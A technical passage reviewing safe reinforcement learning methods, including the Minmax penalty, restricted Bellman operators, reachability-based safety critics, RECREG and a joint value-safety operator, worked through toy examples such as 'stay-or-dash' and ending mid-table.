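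The formula is again the ratio of reward to risk. The product (R_max − R_min) × D is an upper bound on how much more reward one policy can earn than another before the episode ends, and C is the smallest possible difference between their risks. By the theorem, if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below the Minmax penalty, every optimal policy minimises the probability of entering one.

For the two routes, the task rewards are 1 and 2, D is 1 and C is 0.01, so the formula gives −100. The exact threshold is −97, because in this formulation the robot also loses the trip's reward if it crashes. The formula is slightly stricter than necessary, which is harmless. But the theorem's claim that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe is wrong here. At −98, the quiet route is worth 0.01 and the busy route 0, so the robot takes the quiet one.

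The definition of controllability, C, also needs a correction. Two different policies that both always reach the goal have the same failure probability, so C would be zero, and the formula divides by C. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that deterministic tasks have a controllability of 1, which is right if the definition ignores pairs of policies that are equally safe from every state.

The 2024 poster *ROSARL*, by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, makes a weaker claim, that diameter and controllability give only a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. Finding the penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. Checking every policy is impractical even on a small grid, since 20 squares with four moves each give about a trillion deterministic policies.

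### What the chain-walk shows

The paper illustrates the two quantities with a four-state problem called the chain-walk. From the start, action a₁ leads to a middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. Action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From the middle state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Each step has a reward of −1.

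When p = 0, a₁ reaches the goal in two steps and a₂ reaches the unsafe state in one. If entering the unsafe state is penalized no more than any other step, the agent prefers a₂ because the episode ends sooner. a₁ becomes the better action only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. For other values of p, we can calculate the exact threshold from the returns of both actions and compare it with the formula. The highest reward here is 0, which the agent receives after the episode ends.

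| p | Safer action | Diameter | Controllability | Exact threshold | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₁ | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | a₁ | 2 | 0.5 | −2.33 | −4 |
| 0.49 | a₁ | 2 | 0.02 | −2.96 | −100 |
| 0.6 | a₂ | 2.5 | 0.2 | −3.5 | −12.5 |
| 0.9 | a₂ | 10 | 0.8 | −11 | −12.5 |

Near p = 0.5, the two actions have almost the same effect. Controllability approaches zero and the formula's penalty grows without limit, but the exact threshold only approaches −3. The actions become alike in reward as well as in risk, so the numerator of the ratio shrinks along with the denominator. The formula's penalty still grows because it has to be large enough for every reward function in the same range. For example, if a₁ had a reward of −1 and a₂ a reward of 0, the exact threshold at p = 0.49 would be −25.5.

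Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried penalties based on the diameter alone or on controllability alone. Neither was always sufficient, and the diameter alone did worst, so they suggest that controllability may be the more important factor. The table makes this less convincing, because at p = 0.9 the diameter alone gives −10, just short of the threshold of −11, while controllability alone gives only −1.25. Near p = 0.5, controllability alone is more than enough. Which factor matters more depends on whether the danger comes from a long wait for the goal or from actions that barely differ in risk.

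### Learning the penalty during training

Because D and C are hard to calculate, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from its own value estimates. The algorithm tracks the lowest and highest rewards seen and the lowest and highest state values estimated so far, all starting at zero. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest state value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is lower. It can run on top of any method that learns a value function.

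The reasoning is that D × R_min and D × R_max are roughly the lowest and highest values a state could have. This leaves out C, in effect setting it to 1. In a random environment, the penalty is supposed to grow to the required size without further adjustment. Accidental failures reduce the values of nearby states, which can lower the minimum recorded value and so increase the penalty for the next failure.

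The two routes are a case where this does not happen. The highest recorded value is 2 and the lowest stays close to 0, so the learned penalty is about −2. With that penalty, the busy route is worth 1.92 and the quiet route 0.97, so the robot takes the busy route. Its occasional crashes never make the starting state's value negative, so the penalty stays near −2 when it should be below −97.

The estimate can also grow without limit. In stay-or-dash, the only action in B leads to failure, so the value of B is the penalty. The rule then subtracts the highest value, which is about 10, from the value of B to get a new penalty. The value of B falls to match, and the penalty grows by another 10 or so. This continues as long as the agent keeps visiting B. The resulting policy would be safe, but large penalties slow learning.

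The algorithm is therefore a heuristic and lacks the theorem's guarantee. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep essentially the same rule, using the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty. They emphasise that it adds no settings to tune. This version would also fail on the two routes.

### Experiments with lava and hazards

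The first test was a small grid in which an agent has to get around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step gives −0.1. With probability 0.25, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Among fixed penalties from 0 to −5, mild ones led to unsafe policies and severe ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

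They then varied the slip probability between 0 and 0.5. Without slipping, a fairly small learned penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. As slipping became more likely, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer paths, but it still failed more often. No penalty could have prevented this entirely, because the agent starts right next to the lava.

The main experiment used a simulated robot from Safety Gym, a set of tasks similar to those in Safety-Gymnasium. The robot has to reach a series of goals in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. In this version, any collision with a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. The comparison included trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard training method with no safety component, and TRPO with the learned penalty. It also included constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, both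 with a cost limit of zero.

The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, while the other three methods earned more reward but still crashed fairly often. Ordinary TRPO also received −1 for each collision, so a fixed penalty of that size was evidently too small. The robot with the learned penalty still reached its goals but earned less reward, partly because it took detours and the task rewards movement towards the goal. The paper reports averages over ten runs, but the reproduction instructions in the accompanying code repository, geraudnt's *rosarl*, list only three random seeds.

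In another task, the robot had to drive around one large pillar, and random slips made little difference to its failure rate or reward. The method did less well in the original version of the goal task, where hitting a hazard does not end the episode and the robot received the penalty at every step it spent in one. The robot committed fewer violations than it did with the other methods but struggled to earn reward. The theory does not cover this case, because the robot can leave a hazard and carry on, so it is no longer choosing between a safe and an unsafe ending.

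### The safest policy may not be the one the designer wants

Suppose the delivery company accepts a crash probability of up to 0.02. The busy route is then the best permitted choice, but a robot trained with the Minmax penalty takes the quiet one. It would do so even if the reward for the busy route were a thousand times as large, because the penalty would grow with the highest reward. If the robot could also end the episode by staying in its dock, with no reward and no risk, a large enough penalty would make it always do so.

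Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse. They suggest using a fraction of the Minmax penalty for less serious accidents, such as breaking a vase rather than hitting a baby. That would make the agent less cautious, but we can't tell from the theorem how likely an accident would then be.

Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to lead to worse policies when no state is certain to be safe, and recommend a limit on risk for such cases. Unlike in deterministic problems, even the safest policy sometimes fails, so every increase in the penalty lowers its value. Raising the penalty for a crash from 100 to 1,000 lowers the value of the quiet route from 0 to −9.

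A smaller penalty may not produce the best permitted policy either. Suppose there are three routes and the permitted crash probability is again 0.02.

| Route | Reward | Crash probability | Value with penalty M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 0.01 | 1 − 0.01M |
| Middle | 1.4 | 0.02 | 1.4 − 0.02M |
| Fast | 3 | 0.03 | 3 − 0.03M |

The middle route is the best single route within the limit. But it beats the quiet route only when M is below 40, and the fast route only when M is above 160. As M increases, the robot switches directly from the fast route to the quiet one at 100. No penalty makes it choose the middle route. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, give a similar one-step example. (A robot allowed to choose between routes at random could do better than the middle route, a possibility that matters for Lagrangian methods.)

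Ayton and Williams work on missions such as sending an underwater vehicle to explore the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. A vehicle that simply minimised risk would avoid obstacles even when the most interesting samples were next to them. With a generous fixed risk limit, it might go close to an obstacle for a sample worth only slightly more. They therefore let the permitted failure probability rise with the mission's expected reward, but by less and less as the reward increases.

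Any positive limit of this kind makes planning harder, because the risk the vehicle can take in one situation depends on the risk it takes in others. The ordinary Bellman operator picks the best action in each state separately, so it can't account for this. Vulcan, their planning algorithm, instead checks a stricter condition on each possible run by itself. If every safe run satisfies it, the whole policy stays within the limit. The condition also rules out some acceptable policies, which reduced the reward by a few per cent on average on smaller test problems. With it, Vulcan found a policy for a problem with about 35 trillion states in three minutes.

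## Taking the maximum only over safe actions

A designer who doesn't want to choose a penalty can leave the reward alone and restrict the agent's options. In each state s, the Bellman operator then considers only a permitted set of actions S(s), such as those whose immediate cost is at most a limit d:

(T_S Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ in S(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

The agent follows the same rule when it acts, taking the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

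Restricting the maximum to S(s′) gives the same result as an infinite penalty on every other action, because an action worth minus infinity can't be the maximum when another action has a finite value. But the restricted operator skips those entries, so the table contains only real numbers, and the contraction proof still works because S(s′) doesn't depend on the table. The iteration therefore converges to the Q-values of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. That policy never takes a forbidden action, however large the reward.

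The method needs at least one permitted action in every state that the agent can reach through permitted actions. Stay-or-dash violates this condition if the designer considers only immediate safety costs. Arriving in F has a cost of 1, so a limit of zero forbids the only action in B. Dashing from A has no immediate cost and remains permitted, so the agent can still reach B, where the maximum is over an empty set.

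The outcome then depends on what value the program assigns to a maximum over an empty set. If it assigns B minus infinity, dashing also has a value of minus infinity and the agent stays. If it assigns zero, dashing is worth 6 and the agent still stays, but only because the reward is too small. It would dash if the reward were 12. The reliable fix is to find the lost states by working backwards from F, as in the first section, and to forbid every action that might lead to one. The states that still have a permitted action then form the viability kernel.

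### Why the restriction belongs in the update

Running ordinary Q-learning and blocking forbidden actions only when the agent acts can lose reward, as *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows with an example. The agent first chooses between an upper and a lower branch. The lower branch gives a reward of 2. The upper branch forks again, into a safe path with a reward of 1 and a path with a reward of 3 that passes through an unsafe state.

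Ordinary Q-learning values the upper branch at 3 because it counts the reward on the unsafe path, so the agent takes that branch. At the fork, the filter blocks the unsafe path, and the agent gets 1. If the update takes the maximum only over safe actions, the value passed back from the fork is 1, so the agent takes the lower branch and gets 2, also without taking an unsafe action.

In stay-or-dash, the same mistake also makes the policy unsafe, because a filter on immediate costs lets the agent dash into B, where it has no permitted action.

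Kalweit and colleagues extended the example to between one and ten tempting branches and compared their method with Q-learning under a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Both lead to the same policy, but the restricted update needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. An agent trained with the penalty has to enter an unsafe state to learn that it is unsafe. The restricted update avoids this, but it requires knowing in advance which actions to forbid.

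#### Changing lanes on a motorway

Their main experiment trained a simulated car to decide when to change lanes. At each step the car could keep its lane, move left or move right, and the reward was higher the closer it drove to a desired speed. The permitted set combined three rules:

- A lane change must be safe according to a simple prediction of the traffic, and the car must stay on the road.
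- The car must follow a version of the German keep-right rule, based on ten-second gaps to the vehicles ahead.
- The car may make at most two lane changes in ten seconds.

Kalweit and colleagues compared a neural-network version of their algorithm with a filter applied at action time and with two penalty methods, one that changed the reward and one that changed the training loss. All methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps, and they tried 50 combinations of penalty weights for each penalty method. Over ten training runs, with 20 to 80 vehicles on the road, only the agent trained with the restricted update obeyed all the rules at every step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. The penalised agents were either fast with many violations or slow with few. The agent with the filter did worst and never changed lanes.

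The experiment is better evidence about obeying rules than about avoiding crashes, because a separate controller handled braking and the distance to the car in front. The penalised agents also had the safety filter switched on, so they broke only the rules on comfort and keeping right. Keeping the lane always counted as safe, so the car always had at least one allowed action.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained the algorithm on recordings of German motorway traffic, with about 20,000 steps. In simulation, this agent did as well as the one trained on simulated data when there were 20 to 40 vehicles, but their performance diverged with 50 or more.

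### When the permitted actions depend on the policy

The limit on lane changes differs from the other rules because it covers the next ten seconds. Whether a lane change is permitted now depends on how many more the car will make in that time, which depends on its current policy. Kalweit and colleagues learn a second table that predicts the undiscounted total cost over the next few steps under the current policy, and permit an action if this total is within the limit. The permitted set then changes as the agent learns, so the contraction proof no longer applies.

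The iteration can cycle. Suppose a robot has two actions. "Walk" gives a reward of 1 and carries no risk. "Sprint" gives a reward of 3 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a failure, after which the robot receives no more reward. Otherwise the robot returns to its starting state. The designer permits an action if the chance of failing within two steps is at most 0.15, assuming the robot follows its current policy on the second step. The discount factor is 0.9.

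| Current policy | Two-step risk of walking now | Two-step risk of sprinting now | Permitted actions | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 0 | 0.10 | Both | Always sprint |
| Always sprint | 0.10 | 0.19 | Walk | Always walk |

If the robot walks afterwards, one sprint stays within the limit and raises its return from 10 to 11.1. But the improved policy sprints every time, which breaks the limit, so the next update forbids sprinting. The robot then walks, which makes a single sprint acceptable again. The updates alternate between these two policies forever, so half of the policies they produce are unsafe. A robot that sprinted at random with probability 0.78 would just meet the limit, but a greedy policy can't do that.

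Kalweit and colleagues state a theorem that this kind of iteration converges to the best deterministic policy. Their proof assumes that the current policy's action is still permitted when the next update begins, so that each update can only improve the return. That assumption fails here, and the next update replaces always sprinting, which is worth 15.8, with a policy worth 10.

With a limit of zero, no such cycle can occur once the current policy is safe, provided the risk covers the whole future. Every permitted action then leads to a state from which the current policy is safe, and the same holds for every permitted action in that state, so the agent can combine permitted actions freely without leaving the safe region. An unsafe starting policy can leave the agent with no permitted action. In stay-or-dash, suppose the current policy dashes and the designer checks the next three steps.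 Dashing leads to F in two steps, and staying once before dashing leads there in three, so neither action is permitted.

Both problems go away if the designer assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the action in question. The permitted set then depends only on the environment, not on the learned reward values. The designer still has to work out how safe that behaviour can be.

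### Learning the worst margin ahead

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how safe an action is. One version builds on the safety margin m(s), which is negative exactly in failure states. What matters for a run is its lowest margin, since nothing can offset a failure. Let W(s, a) be the highest value that this lowest margin can have if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. In a deterministic problem,

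W(s, a) = min{ m(s), max over a′ of W(s′, a′) }

The worst margin is either the present one or a later one. Actions keep the agent safe exactly when their W is at least zero, so these are the ones to permit.

In 2019, Fisac and co-authors proposed learning W with reinforcement learning, drawing on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory that computes safe sets. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the same equation with the signs reversed, so positive values mean a violation.

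The equation has more than one solution. In stay-or-dash, let the margin be 1 in A and B and −1 in F. Dashing then has a value of −1. The value of staying must equal the lower of 1 and the higher of the two action values in A. Values of 1, 0.3 and −0.5 all satisfy this, and value iteration can stop at any of them, depending on its starting values.

Fisac and co-authors restored uniqueness with a discount factor. For the safest policy, the discounted operator is

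(ΛW)(s, a) = (1 − γ) · m(s) + γ · min{ m(s), max over a′ of W(s′, a′) }

The formula is a weighted average of the run's worst margin if it ended now, which is m(s), and its worst margin if it continues, which is the minimum from the original equation. The weights are 1 − γ and γ, respectively.

The operator Λ is a contraction for the same reason as the ordinary operator T. The only new step is taking the minimum with m(s), and capping two values at the same number can't increase the difference between them. The term (1 − γ) · m(s) cancels, as the reward did. So Λ has one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any starting values.

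### What discounting does to the safe set

The fixed point is unique but no longer exactly right, because discounting shrinks the effect of a distant failure, as it did with the late penalties discussed earlier. Suppose that dashing leads to failure k steps later and that the margin is 1 until then. The discounted value of dashing is 1 − 2γᵏ, but its correct value is −1 in every row below.

| Steps to failure | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
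|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.96 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.88 |
| 7 | 0.04 | −0.86 |
| 20 | 0.76 | −0.64 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With γ = 0.9, an action that makes failure certain seven steps later has a positive value, so the agent may take it. With γ = 0.99, the same happens when failure is 69 or more steps away. Discounting can only raise the value, because the update mixes the worst margin with the present one, which is never lower. The only mistake it can cause is therefore to permit a fatal action.

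A designer can compensate by permitting only actions whose value is above a positive threshold. In the example with γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 catches failures up to 13 steps away, but it would also exclude a state in which the agent could stay forever at a margin of 0.3. Castellano and colleagues, whose alternative is described below, say there is no straightforward way to derive the right threshold from the discount factor.

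The "constraint decay function" described in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids the bias in principle. It equals γᴺ if the first violation comes after N steps and zero if there is never a violation. This is the discounted risk that Massiani and colleagues use. Its operator is also contractive, and its value is above zero for every run that ends in failure, however late, so an exact table separates safe from unsafe perfectly. But with γ = 0.9, a failure 70 steps away gives a value of 0.0006, which a neural network's approximation error could easily hide.

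### The binary Bellman equation

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount and accept that there are several solutions. Their critic b(s, a) has only two values, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. With i(s) equal to 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere,

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

Under the equation, an action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The associated operator can't be a contraction, because the correct table and the table with every action labeled unsafe both satisfy the equation, so applying the operator leaves the distance between them at 1.

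In stay-or-dash these are the only two solutions. Dashing has to be unsafe, but the equation for staying reduces to "staying is unsafe if staying is unsafe", which holds whether staying is safe or unsafe.

Castellano and colleagues prove that for deterministic dynamics, every solution except the all-unsafe one is usable. The states with at least one action labelled 0 form a set, and an agent that starts in this set and avoids actions labelled 1 stays there forever without failing. No state outside the set can reach it, because an action leading into the set would be labelled 0, which would put that state in the set.

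They call such a set maximal, but it need not be the largest safe set. Suppose we add a state C to stay-or-dash with one action, which returns the agent to C. If A and C are not connected, the equation holds whether we label only A safe, only C safe, or both. An agent using the first solution would be safe in A but would wrongly treat C as unsafe. To get the largest set in a finite table, we start by labelling every state outside the failure set safe. Repeated updates then mark the lost states as unsafe, working backwards from failure, and stop at the viability kernel.

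With a neural network, we can't control where the iteration ends in this way. Castellano and colleagues therefore give their algorithm some states and actions known to be safe, so that it doesn't label everything unsafe. The agent explores by choosing at random among actions currently labelled safe. The algorithm uses the right-hand side of the equation to compute labels for the recorded steps, trains the network until it predicts all of them, and recomputes the labels with the new network. It repeats this until the recomputed labels match the network's predictions.

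The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques and five training runs. During training, the method failed less often than the critic of Fisac and co-authors with a discount factor of 0.9999. After training, a policy choosing at random among the actions labelled safe avoided failure in almost every episode. The discounted critic matched this only with high thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

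The theorem applies to the trained network only if the network satisfies the equation in every state, but the algorithm checks the equation only at the recorded steps. The pendulum also has only two state variables, angle and speed, and the competing critic did not get a list of known safe actions.

### Adding the reward

A policy that follows only a safety critic stays as far from failure as it can, which is rarely the purpose of the system. If the critic is fully trained and correct, the agent can instead maximise reward over the actions the critic permits, and it has to take the safest action only when no other is permitted. Training the critic and the reward values together is harder, because the reward values then depend on a safe set that is still changing.

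#### A price for danger in each state

Yu and colleagues use a penalty instead of a hard restriction. Their algorithm learns the worst margin under the current policy, using the discounted update, and requires it to be acceptable from every starting state in the largest safe set. It enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier for each state, a penalty weight that rises while the policy is unsafe from that state. No policy is safe from an irrecoverable state, so the multiplier there rises to a maximum set by the designer. If that maximum is high enough, the policy in such states only reduces the violation, regardless of the reward.

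The safe set depends on the policy, as in the example of walking and sprinting, but the policy does not jump each time an action crosses the limit. The safety values adjust fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. Under this schedule and some technical conditions, Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for finite problems. Their guarantee applies only after training, and agents had more violations early on because they explored the edge of the safe set.

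In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted height range of 0.5 to 1.5. Over five runs, the new algorithm learned to follow the part of the circle inside this range closely, without leaving the range. A method based on a control barrier function, a hand-designed condition that keeps a system away from danger, also avoided violations, but its quadrotor only flew horizontally. A Lagrangian method that limited the total cost tracked the circle better but broke the height limit. On Safety-Gym tasks with simulated distance sensors, the new algorithm had the lowest violation rates and similar or higher returns.

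#### Different goals inside and outside the safe region

After each evaluation, Yang and colleagues' Feasible Policy Iteration algorithm identifies the region from which the current policy never fails. The next policy maximises return inside this region and minimises a safety function, such as the constraint decay function, outside it.

Suppose the first policy in stay-or-dash is to dash. The safe region is then empty, so in A the algorithm compares the danger of each action. Dashing has a danger of 0.9² = 0.81, while staying once and then dashing has a danger of 0.9³ = 0.73, so the new policy is to stay. A is now safe, so the algorithm maximizes return there. It must take the maximum only over actions that keep the agent in the safe region, because otherwise the agent would go back to dashing, which has a return of 11.4 compared with 10 for staying.

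For finite, deterministic problems, Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks, that return inside it never falls, and that both converge geometrically to the best possible result. This is the favourable zero-limit case described earlier. They report no violations on low-dimensional tasks, and fewer violations and better returns than existing methods on high-dimensional ones.

### RECREG and a small permitted risk

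Neither of these guarantees covers a problem in which every action carries some risk. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead seeks the highest return with a failure probability of at most ε. The method also handles rules about sequences of events, such as "return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". A small automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule, and the automaton's current position becomes part of the state.

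RECREG trains a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of failure. The backup policy's update applies no discount before a violation, so late failures count as much as early ones. At each step t, the task policy proposes an action. The agent takes it only if the probability of failure, when the backup policy controls every later step, is below an allowance ε_t. Otherwise, the agent takes the backup policy's action.

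The task policy learns from an operator that reflects this rule:

(B_safe Q)(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] if the lowest achievable failure probability after a is below ε_t, and 0 otherwise

Rejected actions have a value of zero, and the maximum is taken over all actions, including rejected ones. It never selects a rejected action over a permitted one, because Goodall and Belardinelli assume that rewards are never negative, so every permitted action has a value of at least zero, and ties go to the permitted action. For a fixed allowance, the operator is a contraction. When it is applied to two Q-tables, the rejected entries are zero in both, and the other entries then differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the original tables. In stay-or-dash, dashing has a value of 0 and staying has a value of 10.

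If staying had a reward of −1, the operator would fail. Staying forever would be worth −10, but the update would give it a value of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, because dashing at the next step would count as 0. The greedy action would then be to dash. The backup would still block it, so the agent would be safe, but its task policy would be badly trained. Giving rejected actions a value of r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward, would remove the problem.

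#### Which policy measures the risk

Recovery RL, an earlier method with a similar backup, measures risk under the combined behaviour of both policies. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this blocks actions from which a good backup could recover. Measuring risk under the backup alone also prevents the cycle in the walking example, because the task policy no longer affects which actions are permitted. If an overall limit of 0.15 is split evenly over two steps, each step is allowed a risk of 0.075. A sprint has a risk of 0.1, so the robot always walks. This is stable and safe but stricter than necessary, since a single sprint would be within the overall limit.

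The permitted set can still change while the backup is learning. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task values converge anyway, because the estimated risks converge and the labels "permitted" and "rejected" eventually stop changing. That last step requires that no action's true risk exactly equals the allowance. If one did, small errors could keep moving its estimated risk above and below the allowance, and the action's value would keep jumping to zero and back.

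The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with a rule that blocks dangerous actions. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate the permitted set in advance and is protected from the first step. Otherwise it has to estimate them, and the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action many times, including the ones it should avoid. The proof further assumes that checking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough to recognise an excessive risk.

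#### Adding up the allowances

Under the safety theorem, the overall failure probability is at most ε if the allowances add up to no more than ε and the backup's own risk at the start is below ε. This can understate the risk, because the agent can face the backup's initial risk and then the risk that later allowances permit. Let ε be 0.1, with allowances of 0.05 for each of the first two steps and none afterwards. Suppose the backup has a 0.09 chance of failing on the first step and no other action is safer. The backup acts because 0.09 is above the allowance. If the agent survives, the task policy may then take an action with a risk of 0.04. The overall failure probability is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 0.126, which is above ε. The limit would hold if the allowances added up to no more than ε minus the backup's initial risk.

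Equal allowances are also very strict in long episodes. A total of 0.1 over 100 steps leaves 0.001 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore suggest tracking the remaining allowance and deducting only the risk of failing on the current step. The permitted actions then depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, which an ordinary state doesn't record.

#### Results

In small simulated worlds with ten training runs each, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mostly in larger state spaces. The table compares it with ProbShield, a method that divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. Both methods were given the full transition probabilities. Each cell gives the average return followed by the proportion of safe episodes.

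| Task | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RECREG had higher returns than ProbShield in every task, even though ProbShield can in theory find the best policy for the overall limit and RECREG can find only the best one within its step-by-step allowances. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's more complicated set of actions, which makes learning harder. Each method had one result below the required level, but both are within the reported margin of error. The media streaming task has negative returns, so it violates the assumption of non-negative rewards in RECREG's convergence proof.

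They also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural-network model of its surroundings, and tested the combination on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. Over five runs, it scored higher than a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 and an earlier shielding method, with a low rate of violations. The allowance was 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 270 over an episode of 27,000 steps, the longest possible. Because this total is greater than 1, the theorem gives no limit on the failure probability here.

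## Capping the task value by a safety value

A restricted maximum treats all permitted actions alike, however close they come to danger, and someone has to work out which actions to permit. Rao and colleagues instead keep every action in the maximum, but their update caps each action's value at a measure of its safety. A dangerous action then has a low value no matter how much reward follows it.

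### The joint Bellman operator

The agent learns two tables. The joint table Q ranks the actions and so defines the greedy policy. The safety critic Y estimates the worst safety margin ahead if the agent takes an action now and follows the greedy policy afterwards. The agent learns Y with the discounted safety update from the previous section, using the greedy action in place of the safest one.

A margin in metres can't be compared directly with a return, so the designer multiplies the margin m(s) by a scale K. This multiplies every entry of the critic by K as well. Leaving out disturbances, the joint operator gives

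Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r(s, a), K · m(s) } + γ · min{ r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], Y(s, a) }

The formula treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ the run ends after this step, and the value is the reward or the scaled margin, whichever is lower. With probability γ the run continues, and the value is the safety critic's value or the reward plus the best joint value in the next state, whichever is lower.

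If the reward and the continuation are both below their caps, the formula becomes (1 − γ) · r + γ · (r + E[max Q]), which equals the ordinary Bellman update, r + γ · E[max Q]. The operator therefore changes nothing where the agent is safe enough. In a failure state, the scaled margin is negative and caps the critic's value, so every action there has a negative joint value.

The full version includes an adversary that sees the agent's action and then chooses a disturbance, such as a push, to minimize the joint value. The maximum over actions therefore becomes a maximum over actions of the minimum over disturbances. Stay-or-dash has no disturbances, so the short formula is enough.

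### Staying and dashing under the cap

Let the margin be 1 in A, 0.5 in B and −1 in F, and suppose the agent currently stays in A. At K = 1, the critic's value is −1 for F and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85 for B. Dashing from A has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.85) = −0.665. Staying keeps the margin at 1 forever, so its value is 1.

At K = 12, these values give caps of 12 for staying and −7.98 for dashing. The joint value of staying is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1 + 10, 12} = 10, which is its true return. The joint value of dashing is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−7.98) ≈ −6.58, because the cap is far below the continuation and the minimum therefore selects the cap.

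| Scale K | Cap on staying | Cap on dashing | Joint value of staying | Joint value of dashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.67 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | −3.33 | 4.6 | −2.49 |
| 11 | 11 | −7.32 | 10 | −5.98 |
| 12 | 12 | −7.98 | 10 | −6.58 |
| 66 | 66 | −43.89 | 10 | −42.06 |

The agent stays at every scale in the table. Below K = 11, though, the cap lowers the value of staying, for example from 10 to 4.6 at K = 5. From K = 11 upwards, the cap on staying is at least as high as the continuation, 1 + 10, so it has no effect.

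Rao and colleagues interpret the joint value as the result of a game with a safety inspector. The inspector may stop the run at any step, replacing all later rewards with a safety value, and picks the step that is worst for the agent. At K = 5 that is the first step, where stopping gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6. At K = 12 stopping at the first step would give 10.9, which is more than the agent earns by staying forever, so the inspector never stops the run.

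A distorted value can make the agent choose a safe action with a lower return. Suppose we add an action "coast", which gives a reward of 2 and leads to a safe state with a margin of 1 and a reward of 0.5 at every step. Coasting has a return of 6.5, compared with 10 for staying. But at K = 5 both continuations reach the cap, so the larger immediate reward decides. Coasting is valued at 4.7 and staying at 4.6, so the agent coasts and gives up 3.5 of return without becoming safer. At K = 12 it stays.

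At K = 66, the continuation value after dashing has fallen below the critic's value, and the entry for dashing is 11.4 − 0.81 × 66, the same as it would be with a failure penalty of 66. This is because the joint value of F is −K, which passes back through the continuation just as a penalty does. The joint operator therefore includes the penalty method and adds the critic as a second warning, which usually comes earlier.

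### Why the two tables need different learning speeds

Rao and colleagues prove that the joint operator is a contraction when the critic is fixed, and that the critic's update is a contraction when the policy is fixed. The argument is the same as for the discounted safety update in the previous section.

In practice neither stays fixed, because the joint table determines the policy, the policy determines the critic, and the critic caps the joint table. A tiny change in the joint table can alter the greedy action and change the critic's values abruptly.

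Rao and colleagues say only that their analysis does not guarantee a contraction, but an example from stay-or-dash at K = 12 shows that the joint update is not one. The example starts with two joint tables. Staying has a value of 10 in both, while dashing has a value of 9.99 in the first and 10.01 in the second, so the first greedy policy stays and the second dashes. The critic's value for staying is 12 under the first policy and −5.98 under the second, because the second agent stays once and then dashes. After one joint update, staying has a value of 10 in the first table and −5.28 in the second. The tables were 0.02 apart before the update and are more than 15 apart after it.

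Their remedy is to let the critic learn much faster than the joint table. Each update moves an entry part of the way towards its new target, and the step size sets how far. Both step sizes shrink towards zero, but the joint table's shrinks faster, so it becomes negligible compared with the critic's. The critic can therefore evaluate a policy before that policy changes much.

In the extreme case, the critic finishes its evaluation before each change to the joint table. Starting from an agent that dashes, with K = 12, two rounds are enough:

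| Policy evaluated | Critic: stay | Critic: dash | Joint value: stay | Joint value: dash | Next policy |
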